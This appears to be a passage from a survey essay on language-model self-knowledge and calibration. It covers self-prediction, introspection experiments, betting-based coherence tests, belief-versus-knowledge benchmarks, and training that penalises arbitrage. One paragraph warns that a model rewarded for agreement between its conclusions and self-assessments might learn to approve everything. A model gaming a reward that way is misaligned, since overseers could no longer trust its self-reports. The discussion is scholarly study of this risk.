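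But Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. Llama might learn to predict Llama more easily than GPT-4o does because its own habits resemble those it is learning to predict, and a Llama trained from another random starting point might do just as well. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They took a GPT-4o trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed its behaviour without giving it more practice at self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The old and new versions were very similar, so similarity alone explains this result poorly. However, the fine-tuning could have changed the model's behaviour and its predictions in the same direction without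 one depending on the other.

A better test would be to train two OLMo models that differ only in their random initialization to predict the first model's behavior, and score them only on prompts where the two behave differently. If the first model still predicted itself better, similarity could not explain its advantage.

Whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves also depends on what they predict. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to say in advance whether they would know the answer to a question. Binder and colleagues describe the evidence from that work for such an advantage as mixed but generally positive. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage with newer models. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which answers were correct, both for Llama's answers and for its own. Whether an answer is correct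 depends on the world, so a model that knows more has an advantage in this task that it would not have in guessing the second character of another model's response.

### Remembering a stated confidence

One task in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) closely resembles the betting test. The model answers a question and states its confidence. In a separate session, it sees the question again and is asked what confidence it gave. Zeng and colleagues compare its squared error with that of a guesser who always names the model's average confidence. Without this comparison, a model that says 0.95 to almost everything would appear to predict its own stated confidence very well.

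Across this and eight other tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average score of 18 models, 0.147, where 0 is no better than the guesser and 1 is the maximum. In a tenth task, given only to open-weight models, the model had to estimate the gap between its token probabilities for its two most likely answers to a multiple-choice question, or name the second most likely answer. Including this task lowered every open-weight model's average, in one case by 0.040. Because this was one of ten tasks, that model must have scored about 0.40 lower on it than its average on the other nine, which was at most 0.147. It therefore did clearly worse than the guesser, although answers in an unreadable format also lowered its score.

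Strong models made some plain mistakes about their own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its code for a programming problem would use one of a list of built-in functions, such as "max", but only one of its five programs did. An opponent who sold it a ticket for each program at 92 cents, paying one dollar if the program used a listed function, would have made 72 cents per ticket on average. The model's explanation was that using "max" is the usual way to solve the problem, so it seems to have predicted what programmers do rather than what it would do itself. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a false remark added to an arithmetic problem would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

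Fine-tuning improved the scores, but often without any sign that models had special access to themselves. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model was better at predicting itself. The betting test does not distinguish these cases, because a model that prices its own answers correctly loses no money, however it arrives at the prices.

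Whether such a model is introspecting depends on the definition. Binder and colleagues count only knowledge that another model could not get from the first model's training data. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report describe an internal state accurately and that the state help to cause the report. In one of their examples, a Gemini model correctly inferred from the consistency of its replies so far that its sampling temperature was low. On their definition, a model that works out its probability for p and then reports the result is also introspecting.

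### Reports about internal activity

In another test of introspection, in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A correct answer is good evidence of introspection because nothing in the prompt mentions the concept, but Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

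Here too, the result depends on which output is measured. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared real interventions with sham ones in eight models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's "yes" or "no" answers about whether anything had changed contained no information about which interventions were real. But its confidence in those answers separated real interventions from shams with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance. Some information about the intervention therefore reached the model's output, but not the part a user would normally read.

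Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied conflicts between answers, such as when a prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which put them into words. They defined each belief's dominance as how often its answer, "Paris" or "New York", appeared in that text. Strengthening one of the two beliefs internally steered the final answer towards it in 67% to 85% of cases.

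Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then showed models examples labelled with the dominance of a belief and asked them to predict it in new cases. The models often predicted it well above chance. They could have learned this from the wording of the examples, but that doesn't easily explain why their predictions also changed when the researchers strengthened a belief internally. Dominance is not a credence, however, because the researchers define a belief as whatever representation guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Their results suggest that models have some access to the state behind an answer, but not that they know how probable they consider the answer.

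There is also evidence that a model's internal activity contains better-calibrated probabilities than the ones it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses probes to recover well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities are overconfident. It concludes that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probes can't establish this, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses to judge its own confidence, and the model would not know such information in any useful sense.

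### Whether an ideal agent would know its own credences

Some philosophers doubt that even an ideal agent must be certain of its own credences. Timothy Williamson's argument imagines an unmarked clock whose one hand can point to any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 20, they consider 19, 20 and 21 equally likely, so they are certain that it is somewhere from 19 to 21. If it were at 21, they would consider 20, 21 and 22 equally likely and give that claim a probability of only 2/3. The same would be true at 19. They would therefore be certain of the claim only if the hand were at 20, and they give that position a probability of 1/3, so their credence that they are certain of the claim is also 1/3.

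At a threshold of 0.9, this person believes the claim but does not believe that they believe it, so axiom 4 fails even though their credences are coherent at every position of the hand. In terms of possible worlds, accessibility is not transitive, because 21 is accessible from 20 and 22 from 21, but 22 is not accessible from 20.

Brian Skyrms and Haim Gaifman developed theories in the 1980s that treat such doubts as ordinary uncertainty about a fact. These theories of higher-order probability give a central place to the condition

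P(φ | the agent's credence in φ is r) = r.

The person looking at the clock violates this condition. Their credence in "19 to 21" is 2/3 only when the hand is at 19 or 21, and the claim is true in both cases. So on the assumption that their credence is 2/3, they should be certain of the claim. Someone who accepts the condition can reply to Williamson that this person is not ideal, since an ideal agent would account for how its credences relate to the hand's position. Williamson can answer that nobody could make this correction without first knowing their own credence, and this person does not know theirs.

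A test of language models can avoid the dispute by requiring calibration instead of certainty. The person at the clock gives a probability of 1/3 to "I am certain that the hand is from 19 to 21" at each of three positions, 19, 20 and 21. The claim is true at only one of them, so the probability is right on average, and an opponent who did not know where the hand was could not expect to profit by betting at those odds. Similarly, a model that gives a probability of 0.5 to one claim about its own answers has not necessarily made a mistake, even if a bet on that claim would nearly always win. But across many such claims, about half of those it gives a probability of 0.5 should be true.

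### Present and future credences

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agent's current credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. This is also called the reflection principle, but it differs from Christiano and colleagues' principle, which is about an agent's present credences. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 that they have flu might think a test is equally likely to change it to 0.9 or 0.3. The average is 0.6, as the principle requires. If they expected an average of 0.8 after the test, a bookmaker could buy a ticket from them now for 60 cents and expect to sell it back for 80.

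The principle assumes that the agent trusts its later self. For example, someone who expects to be drunk tonight should not adopt the opinion they expect to have then about how well they can drive.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the principle in which no new evidence arrives. They told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to write a long list of answers to the same multiple-choice question, choosing each answer at random according to the model's own probabilities. They recorded the model's probability for every option before each new answer. Because the earlier answers came from the model itself, the average probabilities over many lists should have stayed the same as the lists grew, although the probabilities could vary from list to list. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

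On a sample question for Llama, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it does not reach immediately, but their accuracy figures are evidence against this. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78.0% of the time when asked directly but only 50.0% when its belief came from the long lists, so the distribution it settled into was much less accurate than the one it started with. Starting each list with five answers from separate sessions reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78.0%.

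The average may also drift without any change in the model's belief, because models are bad at writing random lists. In *Failure to Mix*, when models gave several answers in one reply, the second tended to compensate for the first.

A more natural comparison is between an immediate answer and one that follows reasoning. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and averaged their choices over ten attempts with reasoning. They also asked the models to choose immediately and, separately, to predict without reasoning first what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

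Under the reflection principle, a model that expects to say 0.8 after reasoning should say 0.8 now. This success at introspection would also violate that principle if the numbers were credences, but they are probabilities of choosing an action, and it is less clear that the principle applies to those. Naphade and colleagues take the result to show that models have access to their later behaviour, but their study of Qwen3-32B's internal activity suggests a simpler explanation. Asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the prompt, which they think may lead it to analyse the dilemma more carefully. The prediction could then be closer to the reasoned choice just because it was a better answer. That would not explain why, across their four tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them.

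### Believing against one's own judgment

A model could know exactly what it believes and still judge that it should not believe it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses this condition, called epistemic akrasia, in which an agent believes p while also believing that its evidence does not justify believing p. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly infers from a library's source code that one of its functions has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that such investigations are usually defective, without finding any particular error. The agent accepts the warning but continues to believe the flaw exists. It may still satisfy axiom 4, because that axiom concerns whether the agent believes p, not whether it should.

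Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. Some hold that the warning removes the agent's justification for its conclusion, so it should give up the conclusion. Michael Titelbaum holds that the agent should reject the judgment that its reasoning was defective, because the reasoning was sound. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others hold that both the conclusion and the judgment that the reasoning was defective can be justified.

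A practical argument for always giving up the conclusion is that doing so avoids more errors than it causes if warnings are usually right and the agent cannot tell which ones are wrong. Agolli replies that an artificial agent may be able to tell, even if its self-assessment does not reflect this, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep may respond to signs of good reasoning that the self-assessment cannot use.

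For example, suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, of which 800 are sound, and its self-assessment is right about 90% of both the sound and the defective ones. The self-assessment rejects 180 defective conclusions and 80 sound ones. If the agent keeps 30 of those 180 and 70 of those 80, it is right in 70% of the cases where it overrules its self-assessment. Making the agent always follow its self-assessment would remove those 30 errors but also 70 sound conclusions, even though the self-assessment is right 90% of the time.

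It is an open question whether real models are like this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes to find information about confidence that was missing from the models' stated probabilities, but Agolli's argument also requires the model to use such information when selecting which conclusions to keep. Agolli still thinks a model's negative self-assessment can be a good reason to check a conclusion before acting on it.

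Agolli also warns against rewarding a model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because the model might learn to approve every conclusion. Training a model to satisfy axiom 4 carries a similar risk, because the model could learn to predict its own stated probabilities perfectly by answering 0.9 to every question.

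## Whether what a model is certain of is true

A model that predicts its own stated probabilities perfectly may still be wrong about the world. Axiom T, which says that whatever is believed is true, is too strict for threshold beliefs, since even a well-calibrated agent is sometimes wrong about claims it is 90% sure of. The axiom is more reasonable for certainty, because a probability of 1 allows no chance of error.

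There are two ways to test T on a language model. One is to collect the claims to which the model assigns probability 1 and check whether they are true. The other is to check whether the model applies T correctly, inferring p from "Mary knows that p" but not from "Mary believes that p". The second test measures the model's grasp of knowledge and belief rather than its own credences, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

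### The cost of a false certainty

Someone who pays a dollar for a ticket that pays out a dollar if a claim is true could lose the dollar and can't gain anything, so buying it makes sense only if they can't be wrong about the claim.

A bettor who is certain of a claim does even worse when tickets cost less than a dollar. Under the Kelly criterion, they stake all their money, so a single error leaves them with nothing. A bettor with a credence of 0.99 who can buy tickets at $0.90 stakes 90% of their money and still has a tenth of it after a loss.

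The logarithmic score treats certainty the same way. Its penalty is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a false claim is 4.6 if the forecaster gave it 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. A single infinite penalty makes the average infinite, however many other answers are correct.

The Brier score penalizes false certainty far less, since its largest possible penalty is 1. Suppose 99% of the claims that a model calls certain are true. Its average penalty on them is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for a model that says 0.99 each time. A benchmark that reports only Brier scores would therefore show almost no difference between the two models, even though the first would eventually go bankrupt if it bet according to its stated probabilities.

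An agent that updates by conditioning cannot use evidence to correct a false certainty, because if P(φ) = 1, then P(φ | E) = 1 for any evidence E that the agent considered possible.

A tester should allow for rounding, because a model that writes "100%" may mean 99.6%. Even if all 300 answers that a model marks as certain are true, its error rate on such answers could still be near 1%, because a model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right.

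### Accuracy near full confidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 questions about events such as elections and sports results, all settled after the models' training data ended. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Nel reports how often the models were wrong when their confidence was above 90%, but gives no separate figure for answers at exactly 100%.

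| Model | Wrong when above 90% confident | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.7% | 204 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.8% | 191 | 177 |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 27.7% | 231 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% | 228 | 117 |

A calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time at this level of confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave at most 49 such answers, so its excess errors could be due to chance, but Qwen3-235B's excess is too large for that. An opponent who sold Qwen3-235B, for 90 cents, a ticket on each of these answers that paid one dollar if the answer was correct would have made about 22 cents per ticket.

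The last two columns show a problem with Nel's other results. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" should usually have given a number below 50. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did this. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer. If it correctly answered "no" with a confidence of 95, the scoring treated this as a 95% forecast of "yes", with a squared error of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse rests largely on such scores, so it is not well supported. The error rates in the table avoid the problem because they depend on the yes-or-no answer and count both 5 and 95 as 95% confidence.

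Results for newer models vary greatly with the kind of question. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its average confidence was 97.9% and it got 97.1% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as confident, at 97.8%, but got only 84.3% right. GPT-5.6 Sol was also close to calibrated in Rafe and Das's *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which tested it on what police reports said about road crashes.

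In research mathematics, one model's stated probabilities were far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and asked how likely it was to resolve each one. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.093 it would have scored by answering 10% every time. Its estimates were still somewhat informative, since it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

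These are averages over all of a model's answers, and an average can look right when the most confident answers are too often wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports accuracy for the most confident answers to 172 questions from a medical specialty examination. The decision model Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90 to about three quarters of its answers, and 98.5% of those were correct. Microsoft-Decision-1 was right on 91% to 96% of its answers at that level, depending on the language. The ten questions with the most confident errors, at probabilities from 0.967 to 0.999, were all ones that it got wrong in Spanish.

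Not every model is overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in four categories, which ranged from exact arithmetic to facts that a model could not have looked up. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four and tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that was always certain and wrong 37% of the time.

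### Never being certain

An agent can also satisfy T for certainty by never being certain of anything. Jev comes close. Rafe and Das used it to answer yes-or-no questions about 150,000 Texas crash reports, such as whether the driver was tired or had been using a phone. In 2.4 million answers, it never returned a probability of 0 and returned 1 only twice. Its answers are multiples of 0.01, and the lowest is 0.01. This is weak evidence about language models, because *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM".

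A floor of 0.01 on stated probabilities prevents an infinite penalty and adds little to the expected one. For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always says 0.01 has an expected logarithmic penalty of about 0.015. Saying 0.001 would lower this to 0.008, but saying 0 would make it infinite.

The floor inflates estimates made by adding up the probabilities. Jev gave a probability above one half that a report mentioned a pregnancy for only 0.12% of reports, but its average probability was 1.18%. About 80% of that average came from reports it gave 0.01. An agency that used the average to estimate how many reports mention a pregnancy would get about ten times as many as if it counted the reports Jev rated above one half.

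A record of few or no false certainties means little unless the model is also confident about a good share of its answers. Jev's examination results are therefore more informative than its avoidance of stated probabilities of 0.

### A coherent false story

Tests of closure cannot replace checking the facts, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong. A model could be certain that the Danube flows through Paris and not through Budapest. It would then give a probability of 1 to "Budapest is the capital of Hungary" and 0 to "the Danube flows through the capital of Hungary". It would also give every other claim a probability of 1 if the claim would be true with the Danube in Paris, and 0 if it would be false.

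These answers come from a single probability distribution that puts all its weight on one possible world, so the arbitrage profit is zero however many questions the tester asks. The only fault is that this world is not the actual one.

A model with coherent probabilities can still be certain of something false. If it is certain that the Danube flows through Paris, it will pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and an opponent who knows this is false can sell it the ticket and keep the dollar. A slightly incoherent model may be much safer to rely on. Suppose it gives 0.99 to a true claim and 0.02 to its negation. An opponent who doesn't know which is true can sell it both tickets for $1.01 and pay out $1, for a sure profit of one cent. An opponent who knows the truth can sell it only the ticket on the negation and make two cents.

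A tester cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether the model assigns any probability to the way the world actually is, because false answers can be as consistent with each other as true ones. The tester needs outside evidence, such as the settled markets in KalshiBench.

### "Knows" and "believes"

The other way to test T is to check what a model infers when someone else knows or believes something. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, called KaBLE, and tests 15 models on it. Its 13,000 questions were made by putting 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into each of 13 templates. The model answers "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The table shows five of the templates.

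| Question | What logic requires |
|---|---|
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes, by T |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Nothing, so the answer depends on the facts |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes, whether or not p is true |
| Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes, whether or not p is true |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes, by using T twice |

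All the questions are about the facts or about what a user, James, or Mary believes or knows. A model could answer every one correctly and still give a probability of 1 to falsehoods. The questions also don't test whether a model applies T to its own beliefs, which Löb's theorem shows is dangerous for an agent with K and axiom 4.

The benchmark provides less evidence about "knows" than about "believes". When p is false, "I know that p" is false too, and a model has to choose between the user's claim and the facts. Suzgun and colleagues treat no answer as correct in that case, so they score these questions only for true statements. Models did better on true statements introduced by "I know" (92.1%) than on those without such a cue (85.7%). They may have been applying T, but a model that agreed more readily with confident users would show the same improvement. A sharper test would be to ask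 models whether someone who claims to know a falsehood really knows it.

The models failed most clearly on "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" Accuracy was 92.1% when p was true and 54.4% when it was false. This may be because the models treated "believe" like "know". A person can only know p if p is true, so a model that confused the two words would answer "no" when p was false.

Results for newer models count against this explanation. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 24 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. But when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that p",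 the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. If the newer models treated belief as implying truth, they should have made the same mistake with other people's beliefs.

A more likely cause is that models try to correct the user. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

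Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% without an instruction about fact-checking, 80.7% when the prompt forbade it, and 37.2% when the prompt required it. The models could therefore usually separate belief from truth once the prompt made clear which question to answer. They did not test the leading closed models.

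Nguyen and Salim also varied how sure the user claimed to be. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate on false claims when the user claimed to be at most 80% confident. When the user said "I am 100% confident", their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points. People are often certain of things that are false. Denying that the user is certain of a false claim would be correct if certainty implied truth, as it does in van Eijck and Renne's framework.

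Nguyen and Salim describe the error as answering whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. This does not fit their results for "I seriously doubt that p. Do I seriously doubt that p?" A model that was answering "Is p true?" would give the correct answer, "yes", only when p is true, and so would score better on true claims. The models instead scored about 14 points worse on them. They may have been answering whether the user's attitude was justified, which would lead them to answer "no" both when the user believes a false claim and when the user doubts a true one.

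## Whether training causes incoherence and can remove it

Newer models are usually more coherent than older ones, but there are two arguments against expecting further progress to remove the remaining inconsistencies. One is that any system that answers by predicting the next word must contradict itself, and the other is that the usual training objective rewards a model for contradicting itself.

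### Choosing the likeliest answer

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein starts from the fact that a model writes either its most probable next word or one drawn at random. He assumes that token probabilities fit the meanings of the questions, so that the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals that of "no" to "Is A not true?" He calls this semantic coherence and considers it part of rationality. He also assumes that a model asked how likely something is will spread its probability over several numbers.

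In his example, A and B exclude each other, and the model's answers come from three views about how likely they are.

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, but the model's answers are not if it always writes the most probable one. It gives A 30% and B 40%, because view 1 has the most weight. It gives "A or B" 30% instead of 70%, because views 2 and 3 agree on that answer and together give it a probability of 0.6. An opponent can sell the model one-dollar tickets on A and B for 30 and 40 cents and buy one from it on "A or B" for 30 cents. The payouts cancel, and the opponent keeps 40 cents. Drawing answers at random is no better, since the model can then give two different answers to the same question.

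A person torn between the three views would average them and get coherent probabilities of 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor can't do this, because it picks a likely answer instead of weighing the views. He applies the same reasoning to choices. If a model gives the ranking ABC a weight of 0.4 and the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6. It would then pay a small amount for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

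The argument applies directly to stated probabilities, but its assumption about spread-out answers is doubtful. A model can be very unsure about A and still be nearly sure which number to write. If it reasons first, it can list the three views and compute their average, after which "21%" is almost the only sensible continuation. Goldstein considers a model that does this averaging internally, but argues that training discourages it, because the training text contains many different numbers and a technique called regularization penalises extreme predictions.

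That reply is about learning to predict text. Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts encourages it to settle on one number. Drawing from 30%, 10% and 20% with the weights above gives an average Brier score 0.0069 higher, and so worse, than always answering 21%, whether or not A happens. There is some evidence that such rewards improve consistency. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions made a model more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the reward did not include consistency.

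GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts also fit the assumption badly, since the model nearly always repeated the same number and its answers in separate sessions were almost coherent. The argument therefore establishes only that a model whose answers vary between sessions will sometimes contradict itself. This is true of any noisy forecaster, and the contradictions may be tiny.

Semantic coherence does not hold for every model either. Goldstein starts with coherent token probabilities and derives incoherent written answers. But when Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, its first-token probabilities were much less coherent than its written ones, so its inconsistencies must have a different source from the one Goldstein describes.

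Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where it can fit each answer to earlier ones. This agrees with the near-zero incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B when it received all its questions together. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might create its own agent, with beliefs that disappear when the conversation ends.

### Imitating authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy attributes incoherence to the training objective. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who always asserts a claim φ, and half from an author who always denies it. Each author is consistent, but the first writes in a formal style 70% of the time and the second only 30% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a formal text has a 0.7 probability of coming from the first author. A model that imitates the training text perfectly therefore gives φ a probability of 0.7 in formal text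 and 0.3 in informal text.

Training on text rewards this inconsistency. The usual objective is the logarithmic score applied to the next token. With these probabilities, the model's average penalty is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a model that gave φ a probability of 0.5 in both styles. More data or a larger network would bring a model closer to the inconsistent answers, because they predict the text best.

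An opponent can buy a ticket on φ for 0.30 in an informal conversation and sell one for 0.70 in a formal conversation. The payouts cancel whether or not φ is true, so the opponent keeps 0.40 per pair of tickets, or 0.20 per unit of total stake. In general, if the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit is ρ per pair.

The model is coherent within each style. In formal text, it assigns probability 0.7 to φ and 0.3 to its negation. An average of coherent probabilities is also always coherent. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two styles, and the training objective includes no such comparison.

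Dragonevskiy agrees that a model is right to use style as evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user's choice of language or format is no evidence about φ. A model trained on a corpus like this one cannot both imitate the corpus's writers faithfully and give probabilities that do not depend on how the user asks. Dragonevskiy therefore describes the problem as a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need, not as an error in the model's reasoning.

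This reply seems right for questions. The style in which someone asserts a claim can be evidence for it, because some kinds of writer are more reliable than others, but someone who only asks a question has asserted nothing. The right answer is less clear when a prompt gives the model a role. Andrews recommends keeping the same role, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, throughout each test, because a model may not need to give the same probabilities in different roles. He would still count differences between paraphrases as violations.

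The theorem concerns a model trained only to imitate. Chat models have had further training, which can reward giving the same answer in both styles, so the remaining gap has to be measured. Between the Russian and English question formats, an opponent could guarantee an average of 0.151 per ticket against Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 against the 3B version and 0.064 against the 7B version. The figure for SmolLM3-3B, from a different model family, was 0.070.

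The theorem would lead us to expect these gaps, but Dragonevskiy does not treat them as a test because the pattern was noticed only after the data were collected. A small model may also just be worse at Russian. A more convincing test would train models on two invented authors, vary how strongly style reveals the author, and check whether the price gap changes accordingly.

Disagreement among authors can also produce inconsistent yes-or-no judgments, even when the authors write in the same style. Betz and Richardson (2022) explain this with the theory of voting. Suppose three authors rank runners a, b and c in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three put a ahead of b, two put b ahead of c, and two put c ahead of a. A model that learns these shares gives each claim a probability of 2/3. If any probability above 1/2 counts as a "yes", the model judges all three claims true.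 They cannot all be true, even though the model's probabilities are coherent.

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) studied this using training text that it fully controlled. The texts were in an invented language in which each sentence places one of 200 items before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors, each with a consistent ordering of the items, wrote the texts, and their level of agreement varied between collections. Sixty small models, one per collection, were trained to fill in missing words and continue texts.

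The models' probabilities for a sentence and its negation summed to almost exactly one. But the probability they gave a sentence changed with the order of the sentences before it, and their probabilities often violated the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. Training on consistent authors was therefore not enough to make the models coherent.

Some models also violated a transitivity requirement in more than 15% of cases, but this is weaker evidence because, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge, their requirement is not a law of probability. It requires "a is ahead of c" to be at least as probable as the product of the probabilities of "a is ahead of b" and "b is ahead of c". With the three rankings above, that product is 4/9 and the probability of "a is ahead of c" is 1/3, so a coherent model would fail. Adams's bound requires only 1/3.

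### Larger models and Bayes' theorem

Larger models do better than smaller ones on one requirement of coherence, which is updating beliefs consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from five families that had learned only to predict text. If learning to imitate text made models incoherent in general, the larger models should have done worse, because they imitate text better.

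They measured, for example, the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They also measured how probable the model considered that remark from a fan of each author. Bayes' theorem connects these figures:

log(odds after the remark) − log(odds before it) = log(P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)).

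Imran and colleagues computed both sides for 6,460 combinations of authors, remarks and similar items, and scored each model by the correlation between the two sides. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.477, and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored 0.743. Across all models, the score correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

The models nevertheless changed their probabilities far too little. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the slope relating actual to required changes was 0.48, so a remark that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by about three. The score does not measure this shortfall because it is a correlation. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should on the log-odds scale would score a perfect 1 while still violating Bayes' theorem. The choice of measure may also explain why these results differ from those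 of Fluri and colleagues, who found little improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues point out that Fluri's test measured the size of the errors, which can penalize a model for being more confident.

The result is compatible with both arguments for built-in incoherence. It concerns token probabilities, which Goldstein assumes are coherent in an ideal model, rather than written answers. It also does not compare styles, as Dragonevskiy's theorem does, and a good imitator should predict a sentence about the speaker's favourite author well. The result does count against the broader idea that predicting text leaves a model's probabilities incoherent. It is weak evidence about current chat models, because the study covered no model above 14 billion parameters and none with further training. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since adapted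 the score to probabilities that models state and to those that probes recover from the models' internal activity.

### Training against a trader

If the objective never compares two contexts, an obvious remedy is to add a term that does. Dragonevskiy penalised models for the profit an opponent could guarantee against them. The opponent could trade a claim against its negation, or the same claim across the Russian and English formats. If p is the first-token probability, the best profits per ticket are

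|p(φ) + p(not φ) − 1| / 2 and |p(φ in Russian) − p(φ in English)| / 2.

Each version of Qwen2.5-1.5B also learned to answer factual questions correctly. A control group had only this factual training.

In the first experiment, the median profit on negations in new questions fell to 0.003, compared with 0.237 before training and 0.331 in the control group. But in two of the four runs, the models became coherent by giving answers that no longer tracked the truth, and they did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons. Some gave 0.5 to everything, which leaves the opponent no profit on either kind of trade. Others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

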